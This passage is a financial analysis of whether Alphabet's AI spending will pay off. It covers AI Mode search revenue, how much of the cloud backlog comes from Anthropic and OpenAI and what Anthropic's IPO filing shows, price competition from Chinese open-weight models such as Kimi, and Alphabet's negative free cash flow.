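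Schindler's best defence is that most AI Mode searches are ones people wouldn't otherwise have made on Google, but that doesn't guarantee that AI Mode raises revenue. Suppose 1,000 ordinary searches earn 5 cents each, or $50 in total, and Google then gets 200 AI Mode searches that earn 2 cents each, or $4. If 90 of those 200 replace ordinary searches, Google loses $4.50 from ordinary searches and its total revenue falls to $49.50.

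- If 50 of the 200 replace ordinary searches, Google loses $2.50 and gains $4. Its revenue rises to $51.50.
- If 90 of them replace ordinary searches, Google loses $4.50 and gains $4. Its revenue falls to $49.50, although most AI Mode searches are still additional.

In this example, Google breaks even if 80 of the 200 AI Mode searches, or 40%, replace ordinary ones, because an AI Mode search earns 40% as much as an ordinary one. But if an AI answer costs a cent to produce and an ordinary results page costs almost nothing, Google's profit rises only if fewer than 20% of AI Mode searches replace ordinary ones. Google can raise that threshold by earning more from each AI Mode search, and in October it began to expand ads in AI Mode beyond the United States. But many of these searches come from people still researching a purchase, and advertisers may pay less to reach them.

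The comparison with last year's Search may also be too harsh, since some people would have taken their questions to a chatbot if Google hadn't offered one. A study described by UCLA Anderson Review found that people who took up chatbots stopped typing their questions into Google but saw about as many search ads as before. The ads appeared mostly beside searches for a particular site or company, which people kept making. This is reassuring for Google's existing business, but it also suggests that the questions Google wins back with AI Mode were never worth much to advertisers.

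If Alphabet is right about AI Mode, advertising will catch up with the extra searches, and the chips it uses for Search will earn their own return. If its critics are right, much of that spending protects revenue Search already earns. It could still be worthwhile, because Search takes in about $253 billion a year, and losing 12% of that with no saving in costs would cancel Cloud's $30 billion gain. But avoiding a loss doesn't appear in the accounts as growth, so investors would see the capex and depreciation without any new revenue to offset them.

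The fourth-quarter results should help show which of the two explanations is better, although Ashkenazi has warned that a strong end to 2025 will make growth look weaker again. Paid clicks will be more useful than revenue because currency affects them less. If growth in paid clicks slows further while searches keep growing quickly, it will be hard to blame exchange rates or the World Cup.

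## How much of the demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic?

Wood thinks too much of the demand behind profits like Google Cloud's comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says the two account for about half of the combined backlog at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. 龙 reports that this backlog was $2.34 trillion at the end of June 2026, up 186% in a year.

龙 doesn't explain how Wood arrived at half. The cloud companies publish their total backlogs, but the best figures for a single lab come from Anthropic, which filed an IPO prospectus on 26 October. An amended version dated 2 November gives the minimum Anthropic must pay three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds the yearly averages.

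| Supplier | Minimum payment, $ billion | Period | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 – July 2033 | 16.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 – April 2036 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 – June 2033 | 6.7 |

These minimums total $276.2 billion, about 12% of the backlog Wood counted. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, at least some of it to Google. If all of that were included, Anthropic would still owe only about 18% of the backlog.

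If Wood's estimate of half is right, OpenAI has promised the cloud companies roughly $740 billion to $890 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'At some point you've got to make money'*, reported in June that investors valued OpenAI at close to $1 trillion. OpenAI's commitments would therefore equal most of that valuation.

### Anthropic's share of Google's backlog

Google Cloud's backlog rose from $462 billion at the end of March to $514 billion at the end of June. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11%*, gives $567.7 billion for the end of September, but that figure covers all of Alphabet, so it isn't exactly comparable.

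Anthropic's minimum is about 21% of the September total. This slightly overstates its share, because Anthropic has already used some of the computing and added to the contract in October. The share could be as high as 48% if Alphabet also counts the later TPU computing and supplies all of it. Alphabet may well not count it, since the payments depend on delivery, pricing and other conditions. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic leaves these payments out of its own table of commitments.

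In July, Pichai described demand for Google Cloud as "strong, diversified". He named several buyers of its AI infrastructure, including Pfizer, Deutsche Börse and the AI lab Ineffable Intelligence, but not Anthropic. Even with many customers, Google Cloud could still depend on a few of them for much of the spending.

### The labs' share of cloud revenue

Backlog mostly represents revenue expected in future years. Jefferies' technology analysts estimated that the two labs supplied about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 25% of revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They expected the labs' share of revenue at Amazon's cloud to rise from 6% to between 12% and 18% in the third quarter. No method is given for these estimates either.

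The Azure figure must be mostly OpenAI, because Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft began only in November. The Google figure looks high. Google Cloud Platform is the part of Google Cloud that rents out computing; another part sells office software. If the platform brought in 80% of Cloud's $24.8 billion that quarter (an assumed share), 45% of its revenue would be $8.9 billion. But Anthropic spent only $5.6 billion on computing from all its suppliers that quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

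OpenAI would have had to pay Google the other $3.3 billion, and more if Anthropic spent anything with Amazon. Even if the platform brought in just 60% of Cloud's revenue, the two labs would have needed to pay $6.7 billion. Jefferies may have counted money that Anthropic doesn't record as its own computing cost, such as what other businesses pay Google to use Anthropic's models. Otherwise, 45% is probably too high.

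Anthropic still matters a great deal to Google Cloud's growth. Anthropic's computing bill rose by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters. If half of that increase went to Google, it would account for more than a third of Cloud's growth over the same period.

### How firmly the contracts bind

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the minimum even if it uses less computing. If it used only $90 billion worth of Google's computing by July 2033, it would owe another $31.3 billion, subject to certain adjustments. Zinner explains that Anthropic can leave either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The Microsoft contract is similar, except that Anthropic can also cancel any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver.

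Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much less binding. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there through 2029, more than the $45 billion in earlier reports. But the agreements' initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. At full capacity, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than twice the average annual minimum for Google.

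If Anthropic ran short of money, it could therefore cut its spending with SpaceX long before it had to default on Google. This is good for Google's backlog but bad for SpaceX, though Alphabet would bear some of the loss as a SpaceX shareholder.

Google also has to deliver the computing before it can collect, so a construction delay postpones the revenue however firm the contract is.

### How an investment in a lab becomes profit

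A made-up example shows how the circular deals that Wood calls financial engineering can produce a profit.

1. A hyperscaler buys a tenth of an AI lab for $10 billion, which values the lab at $100 billion.
2. The lab spends $10 billion on computing from the hyperscaler. Providing it costs the hyperscaler $6 billion in cash, so it makes an operating profit of $4 billion.
3. Another investor buys a few existing shares at a price that values the whole lab at $300 billion.
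4. The hyperscaler's stake is now worth $30 billion, and it records a gain of $20 billion as other income.

The hyperscaler has reported $24 billion of profit before tax, but it has $6 billion less cash than when it started. If the lab's valuation falls back to $100 billion, the hyperscaler will have to record a loss of $20 billion.

Google's dealings with Anthropic partly follow this pattern. Under an agreement signed in March, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more. Even if Anthropic spent all $30 billion on Google's computing, that would cover only a quarter of the minimum it owes, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

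The further $20 billion also depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Google can defer payments if Anthropic misses them. This protects Google's investment, but Anthropic might not get the money just when it is struggling to pay its cloud bills. Google had a separate option to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing price, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) found no sign in the filing that Google had used it.

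Other suppliers offer similar help. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. The chipmaker Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and finances the rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, each $10 billion borrowed would grow to $15.4 billion in five years.

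### Are the profits only on paper?

Wood attributes a $222 billion rise in four hyperscalers' profit entirely to a $224 billion rise in their other income, which may be unfair to the companies. If his profit figure is after tax and his other income figure is before tax, the 21% US tax rate would reduce the rise in other income to about $177 billion. The rest of their profit would then have grown by $45 billion, or roughly 13%, which is modest for companies spending this much.

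Another sceptic, the Wall Street analyst David Woo, found a smaller effect. Woo, who had been betting against AI shares, calculated that big technology companies' earnings growth would be about 30% lower without Amazon's and Google's gains on Anthropic, according to 张, in *华尔街资深分析师David Woo*. His figure suggests that Anthropic alone can't explain the whole rise, but it doesn't refute Wood's, because he left out gains on other companies and looked at one earnings season.

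Operating profit is a better test because it excludes these gains. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter, or about 17% excluding the 2025 fine, although its shareholdings lost $8.7 billion. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX.

Google Cloud's operating profit includes what the labs pay for computing. Those payments add just as much to profit when the money comes from investors as when it comes from the labs' own sales. To judge whether that profit will last, we have to look at the labs' finances.

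### Can the labs pay?

Anthropic now has a large business of its own. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic had 11,900 customers each worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

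| Anthropic, 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 70% | 48% | 58% |

Wood's description of Anthropic as unprofitable is now only partly right. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half, but nearly all of it was an accounting effect. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and when its rising valuation made them more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss. Excluding this effect and some other items, including pay in shares, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion. Pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from paying Google. Anthropic also had free cash flow of about $3.5 billion.

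In October Shontell cited a claim that Anthropic's growth might have flattened. The company's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, but the increase of $5.4 billion was smaller than the second quarter's increase of $6.9 billion.

Quarterly totals can also hide months with little or no growth. Suppose monthly revenue was $2.4 billion in April, $3.6 billion in May and $5.6 billion in June, then stayed at about $5.65 billion from July to September. Third-quarter revenue would still be 46% higher than second-quarter revenue, even though monthly revenue had hardly grown since June. The later figures therefore confirm that growth slowed, but they don't show whether it stopped for a while.

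Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown in growth on a run of models weaker than OpenAI's, and possibly on seasonal effects, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

The computing bill is more worrying, because it took about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's computing in the first half went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic could do less research for a while without turning away current customers, but the minimum payments would limit the savings.

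Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure now total $895.4 billion, but at the end of June it had only $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice, for instance if they find a cheaper model. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who make multiyear commitments.

For now Anthropic has plenty of cash. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were priced at $83. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*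 (2026).

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97, still 17% above the listing price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Wood expects investors to stop financing the buildout at some point, but in November they were still eager to finance Anthropic's part of it.

If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year, its cash would last a little under four years. This assumes that, after $70 billion of commitments in the first year, the remaining $826 billion fall due evenly over the following seven. Anthropic's third-quarter results imply other costs of about $21 billion a year, not counting pay in shares, so it would lose about $23 billion in the first year and about $71 billion a year after that.

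That estimate assumes Anthropic received all the money from the listing, although existing shareholders were selling too, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also leaves out any saving from cancelling the SpaceX contract. Anthropic can probably survive a year or two without growth, but it needs to grow a lot to honour contracts that run into the 2030s.

OpenAI is harder to assess, even though Wood's figures imply that it owes much more. Lichtenberg reported that it was unprofitable in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list its shares in 2027, and until then it doesn't have to publish accounts like Anthropic's. Woo said that Nvidia had reportedly guaranteed $125 billion for OpenAI. If so, some suppliers may be relying on Nvidia's finances as much as on OpenAI's.

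### If a lab paid only half

Suppose Anthropic gets into trouble and pays Google only half of its average minimum of $16.5 billion a year, and Google rents the other half of the capacity to new customers at a discount. The last column compares the lost revenue with Google Cloud's operating profit, now about $44 billion a year.

| Discount for new customers | Revenue from the capacity, $ billion | Lost revenue, $ billion | Share of Cloud's profit |
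|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.9 | 1.7 | 4% |
| 40% | 13.2 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 60% | 11.6 | 5.0 | 11% |
| No new customers | 8.3 | 8.3 | 19% |

Google could afford any of these losses, even before using idle chips for its own services.

The wider effect on prices could cost Google more. If Anthropic failed because customers wanted less AI computing or would pay less for it, Google's other customers would also ask for discounts. They pay about $106 billion a year, so a 10% price cut for all of them would cost Google $10.6 billion a year, over three times the loss in the 40% row. Long contracts would delay part of that loss. Google's stake in Anthropic would fall in value at the same time, and because the shares now trade every day, Alphabet would know the size of the drop right away instead of at the next private funding round.

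## Could cheaper Chinese models take away the return?

Wood expects cheap Chinese models to force American companies to cut their prices. His main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In the week to 27 September 2026, leading Chinese models handled 76.1 trillion tokens there, against 14.2 trillion for leading American ones, 龙 reports. In late April the Chinese total was 4.4 trillion. Wood also cited a Silicon Data index in which the average price of a million tokens fell to a record low of $0.98, 52% below its peak in May.

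American models were growing fast too. They handled 5.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 21 June, according to Jefferies' June note. Their total therefore grew about 2.5-fold in 14 weeks, while the Chinese total grew 3.6-fold.

### How much do companies use Chinese models?

OpenRouter is only one way to reach a model. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's own APIs, which let customers' software use its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October. That is about 320 trillion a week, over four times the total for Chinese models on OpenRouter.

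Even this comparison is rough. Models split text into tokens differently, and a token a model reads usually costs much less than one it writes. Google's figure covers all its models, while Wood's covers only leading ones, and some requests may appear in both counts. Chinese models also run in many places besides OpenRouter, including their developers' own services and customers' servers.

A survey for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, gives a better idea of the whole market. Morning Consult questioned 400 American executives in September about their companies' AI spending. According to 凤凰网's summary, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), open-weight models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year. The growth rates in the survey imply that this is a share of tokens. In July, by contrast, Chinese models alone handled about 58% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter,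 according to 李. OpenRouter's users are clearly keener on Chinese models than American companies in general are.

Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Menlo estimated that companies used about 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month at an average of 13 cents per million, or roughly $380 million. If that was 19% of all tokens, closed models handled about 12,400 trillion at 70 cents per million, or $8.7 billion. Open-weight models therefore accounted for only about 4% of spending. Chinese models accounted for 89% of open-weight spending, and Kimi alone accounted for 61%.

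OpenRouter shows the same pattern. A commentary in Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's share at about 12% of the platform's tokens but roughly half of its spending. Anthropic therefore brought in about seven times as much per token as the other companies did on average. At Menlo's price of 13 cents per million tokens, all 76.1 trillion Chinese tokens in Wood's figure would have cost about $10 million, compared with the more than $2 billion Google Cloud takes in each week.

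Company payments also suggest that most businesses that use Chinese models add them to American ones rather than switching. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and spending software, tracks how many pay for platforms that offer open-weight models. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that in June 96.4% of these users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the typical business that bought any AI.

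Ramp's measure may overcount users of open models, because some of these customers may use the platforms only for closed ones. It also misses companies that run Qwen on their own servers. But the result is consistent with Menlo's, since a small group of heavy users can account for a large share of tokens.

One of those users, the start-up Lindy, switched all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. Another, Thomson Reuters, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, which it had previously used Claude to do, according to Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

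Wood's argument can hold even if Chinese companies earn little. If a customer can credibly threaten to leave for Kimi, an American lab may have to cut its price to keep that customer. The lab would then lose revenue without the Chinese model gaining share.

### How large is the quality gap?

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By the time Kimi matched that score, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

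The gap depends on when it is measured. Raschka's figure was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. On Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, Kimi trailed the leader by only 3 points in October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had been about that large before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

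Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Customers' own work is probably more like a private test. The labs may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

How far Kimi trails Claude Opus 5.5 depends on the task, so a company that automates invoices may see no gap while a research laboratory sees a large one. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi beat Opus by 73% to 70% on a test of business-software tasks but lost by 52% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. By Moonshot's own figures, it was 25 points behind Opus on a test of scientific computing.

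### What does a small gap do to prices?

A customer should pay extra for a better model only up to the value of its better results. Suppose an open-weight model costs $10 per 100 tasks and gets 90 of them right, while a closed model gets 95 right. If each mistake costs $4 of an employee's time to fix, the closed model's five fewer mistakes save $20, so the customer should pay at most $30 per 100 tasks for it.

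If each mistake costs $200, as it might in legal work, the closed model saves $1,000 and can sell for up to $1,010. The same gap in quality can therefore support very different prices. Once the next open-weight model also completes 95 tasks, the closed lab can't charge more than that model's price unless it has something better or offers a more reliable service.

Most business use is closer to the $4 case. Axios points out that routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service rarely need the smartest model. Nolan reports that Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, made up only 6% of the tokens companies bought from Anthropic in Ramp's data, and 11.4% of what they spent on them.

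New abilities help the closed labs avoid this. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while a task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it. A lab can charge a premium for each new ability for several months before open models catch up. But it must keep paying for research to find the next one, and a data centre has to earn money for far longer than three months.

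The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is no longer as cheap as Wood's argument suggests. It costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, which is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot charged a third less for it than for its weaker predecessor, so competition is pushing down Chinese prices as well. Cheaper Chinese models remain available for simpler work, and anyone can offer Kimi at a lower price now that its weights are public.

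### Selling models and renting computing

Alphabet sells access to Gemini and rents out computing power on which customers can run any model. Cheap open-weight models threaten Gemini sales, but customers still need chips to run those models.

Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a closed model that uses $50 of computing, and an open-weight model could do the same work with $20 of computing. If the customer switches, Alphabet's gain or loss depends on which provider the customer used before and which it uses afterward.

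| Before the switch | After the switch | Alphabet's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Open-weight model on Google Cloud | $100 → $20 |
| Gemini | Open-weight model on the customer's own servers | $100 → $0 |
| Claude, running on Google's chips | Open-weight model on Google Cloud | $50 → $20 |
| Claude, running on Amazon's chips | Open-weight model on Google Cloud | $0 → $20 |

In the third row, the customer would have to use the open-weight model 2.5 times as much for Alphabet to earn what it did before. If the open-weight model needed as much computing and was cheap only because its supplier took a smaller profit, Alphabet would lose nothing in that row. A falling token price can therefore hurt a lab without hurting the owner of the chips.

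Direct sales of tokens are probably a small part of Google Cloud's revenue. If Google charged Menlo's average closed-model price of 70 cents per million tokens, 320 trillion tokens a week would bring in about $12 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Cloud's current revenue. If that price halved and use didn't grow, Google would lose about $6 billion a year, equal to 13% of Cloud's operating profit. These estimates are rough because Google sells many cheap models and doesn't publish its average price.

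Alphabet faces a larger indirect risk from labs that pay Google Cloud with money they earn by selling tokens. Parekh reports that OpenAI plans to buy Google's TPUs and that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve them. These orders make Alphabet less dependent on Gemini's success and more dependent on the success of OpenAI and Anthropic.

AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* argues that when models are nearly identical and customers can switch freely, competition pushes the profit on them towards zero. Value then moves to companies that control power and computing, or that already have the customers. Alphabet has both, so it should cope better than a company that sells only models. But the argument assumes that computing stays scarce. If everyone builds too much of it, chip rents will fall too.

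### When does a lower price bring in more money?

The Jevons effect raises revenue only if use grows more than enough to offset the lower price. If the price falls by a fraction *d*, use has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − *d*) to keep revenue level. That factor is about 2.1 for the 52% fall in Wood's index and 5 for an 80% price cut.

Profit is harder to protect than revenue, because the extra tokens take more computing power. In this invented example, a lab starts by selling 100 trillion tokens at $1 per million and pays 40 cents per million to rent the chips.

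| | Tokens, trillion | Lab's revenue, $ million | Paid to the chips' owner, $ million | Left for the lab, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Price halves, use doubles | 200 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Price halves, use grows sixfold | 600 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Price and computing cost both halve, use doubles | 200 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

In the second row, the chips' owner earns twice as much, while the lab loses two thirds of its margin. In the last row, better software or chips have halved the computing cost per token. The lab is as well off as before, but the chips' owner earns no more, even though token use has doubled. So the Jevons effect helps Alphabet's data centres only if token use grows faster than the computing cost per token falls.

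Over the past year, according to Menlo's figures, the average price of open-weight tokens fell 3.3-fold while use grew 22.5-fold, so spending on them grew nearly sevenfold. American companies' spending on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also grew more than sevenfold, to $122.7 billion. Spending on American models rose as cheap Chinese models spread, so it seems unlikely that the Chinese models have already taken the market.

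More recent figures are less favorable for Alphabet. Ramp found that the price its customers paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, to $0.68, and warned that higher use might not offset the drop. Among the top 1% of spenders, monthly AI spending per employee fell 9.7% in August. Summer holidays may explain part of that fall, and by October these companies were spending a median of $10,200 per employee, well above the August figure. Total AI spending reached a new peak in October, but it was only 1.65% higher than in September, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

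Google's token figures allow a similar check. Use through its APIs nearly doubled in two quarters, from 16 billion to almost 32 billion tokens a minute. If Google's average price had fallen by 52% over the same period, its revenue from these tokens would have fallen by about 4%.

But the average price can fall even if no one cuts prices. Suppose customers buy one million tokens from an expensive model for $2 and one million from a cheap model for 20 cents, an average of $1.10 per million. If they then buy ten million cheap tokens and still one million expensive ones, the average falls by two thirds, to about 36 cents, while total spending rises from $2.20 to $4.

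This probably explains some of the fall in Wood's index. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now produce 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter, and many of their steps are simple enough for a cheap model. American labs have also cut their own prices. But Ramp didn't think Chinese models caused the trends it saw, since most of the growth came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper models. American labs can therefore put pressure on each other's prices without Chinese competition.

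### Small models on a company's own servers

In June Jefferies wrote that "falling token prices should lead to rising DRAM prices" (DRAM is the main type of computer memory). Memory makers gain wherever the work is done, but Alphabet mostly loses work that moves to a customer's own server. According to 李, Jefferies warned in September that small models running on such servers could leave some cloud data centres as stranded assets.

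Alphabet may lose a much smaller share of its computing work than of its requests. Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests a day to Alphabet's cloud. 800 are simple and take one unit of computing each, and 200 are hard and take ten units each. If the company moves all the simple requests to its own servers, Alphabet loses 80% of the requests but only 800 of the 2,800 units of computing, or 29%.

Owning a server is also cheap only if it stays busy. If a server costs $10 an hour to own and run and can produce 20 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 50 cents at full use. They cost $5 if the company needs the server only a tenth of the time. A cloud company can share its machines among customers who need them at different times, which gives it a lasting advantage over all but the largest or steadiest users.

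Small models and Kimi K3.1 Pro are separate threats to Alphabet, although Wood's argument draws on both. Kimi's 3 trillion parameters fill 1.5 terabytes of fast memory even at half a byte each, so most companies that want to use it will rent computing power. The models that come closest to matching the leading American ones are therefore the least likely to move work out of data centres.

### What Alphabet can offer that Kimi can't

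Porat's two conditions for a return, as Lake reported them, also suggest how Alphabet could compete with free models. The first was to add value for partners. Against Kimi or Qwen, this means selling something customers can't get by downloading the weights, such as a safe connection to their own data, tools for managing thousands of agents, or somebody to call when the system fails. Spending by Gemini Enterprise customers is growing rapidly, which suggests some businesses will pay for this.

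But other companies can also add that value to a Chinese model. The legal technology company Harvey used to customise closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan reports that Harvey has now built its own model on Kimi K3 and found it better than leading American models at complex legal tasks. Lawyers who use Harvey may well be paying for something distinctive, but Google no longer supplies the underlying model.

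Porat's second condition, supplying computing efficiently, is the stronger defence. Suppose Alphabet sold tokens at $1 per million that cost 40 cents to produce. If the price fell 52%, to 48 cents, and the cost fell 78%, as Gemini's did over 2025, Alphabet would still keep 39 of those 48 cents. Its profit per million tokens would be down from 60 cents, but it would need to sell only about 1.5 times as many tokens to earn the same total profit.

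The same efficiency would let Alphabet run open-weight models cheaply for customers who prefer them. Rivals are also improving, and Alphabet now sells them its chips, so it can't count on keeping the whole advantage. Still, Alphabet designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, which gives it more ways to respond to a price war than a lab that rents both.

Porat has treated Chinese AI as serious competition before. At Davos in January, according to Semafor, she said heads of state would rather work with the United States but would turn to China if American companies were absent. This is a reason to build early in foreign markets, but it doesn't do much to answer Wood's question, because Alphabet could win those customers and still have to match Chinese prices.

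### What could hold Chinese models back

Some companies and governments will refuse to use Chinese models whatever they cost. Customers who download the weights don't have to send their data to a Chinese server, but nobody can easily tell from a model's parameters whether it will behave badly in some rare situation. Banks and defence contractors may decide that the saving isn't worth the risk.

Chip supply also limits Chinese labs. American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips, which makes it harder for them to serve the whole world from their own data centres. They already have many foreign customers, and Moonshot told Shontell that 70% of its use comes from outside China. But if they can't serve everyone who wants their models, some of the work of running them will go to companies that rent out chips, possibly including Google.

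American labs also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese models after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and critics took the lull as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design, and 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro arrived despite the defences. One release is too little evidence to settle the dispute. If the critics are right, better defences could widen the gap between American and Chinese models and give American labs more control over their prices.

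Chinese labs may also stop releasing their best models for free. Stanford HAI, a research institute, considers it uncertain whether their business strategies can last. Sequoia Capital, an American investor, cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they haven't announced a final policy. Customers could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

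Washington could ban the models before they take away the return. The industry opposes restrictions, at least publicly. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes an open letter in which Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and dozens of other companies defended access to the latest models wherever they come from. OpenAI's signature counts against Wood's suspicion that the labs want a ban to protect themselves, although signing a letter takes little effort.

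A ban on Chinese models would probably raise American prices by less than the labs might hope. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which Raschka puts about six months behind the best closed models. Amazon can afford to give a model away if customers then rent Amazon's computers to run it. Without Kimi, American businesses could still use a free model about three months older to bargain for lower prices, and Alphabet's customers abroad could keep using Chinese models.

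## How is Alphabet paying, and who would bear a loss?

Until 2026, Alphabet's businesses brought in more cash every quarter than the company spent on data centres and other equipment, and it returned much of the surplus to shareholders. In the first half of 2025, it spent $28.3 billion buying back shares. This year it has bought back none and has sold new shares and bonds instead. Free cash flow was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative quarter since Alphabet listed in 2004, and negative $9.1 billion in the third.

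### The third-quarter shortfall

Higher capex explains only part of the third-quarter figure. Rijo reports that cash from operations fell 13% from a year earlier, to $42.3 billion, even though operating profit rose 30%. The table reconciles the large profit with the cash shortfall.

| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Depreciation (no cash paid) | +8.4 |
| Staff pay in shares (no cash paid) | +8.6 |
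| Paper losses on securities | +9.0 |
| Other items (the remainder) | +7.2 |
| Working capital | −17.4 |
| **Cash from operations** | **42.3** |
| Capex | −51.4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** |

Working capital is money tied up in daily business, such as goods Alphabet hasn't sold and bills its customers haven't paid. Changes in working capital added $3.8 billion to Alphabet's cash a year earlier. This time, inventory used $3.2 billion of cash, unpaid customer bills $3.9 billion, tax payments $3.7 billion and the broad category "other assets" $7.8 billion. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine in July, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter.

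If working capital hadn't changed, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion positive. Some of the money should come back, for instance when customers pay for the TPU systems in Alphabet's inventory. But Alphabet's plan requires at least $63 billion of capex in the fourth quarter, and its operations brought in only about $60 billion in the third, even excluding the change in working capital. Free cash flow will probably be negative again unless the Christmas advertising season is very good.

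The gap could be much larger in 2027. Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion in cash over the four quarters to September. If that grows 13% a year, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it will reach about $210 billion in 2027. If capex that year is $300 billion, the figure Gerut cited, Alphabet would need about $90 billion from other sources, plus enough to pay its dividends.

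### Where the new money comes from

In June Alphabet announced that it was raising $84.8 billion by selling shares, but it received only about $50 billion that month. Of this, $20.5 billion came from a public sale of ordinary shares, $10 billion from the investment group Berkshire Hathaway and $19 billion from preferred shares, which pay 6.25% a year and must later convert into ordinary shares.

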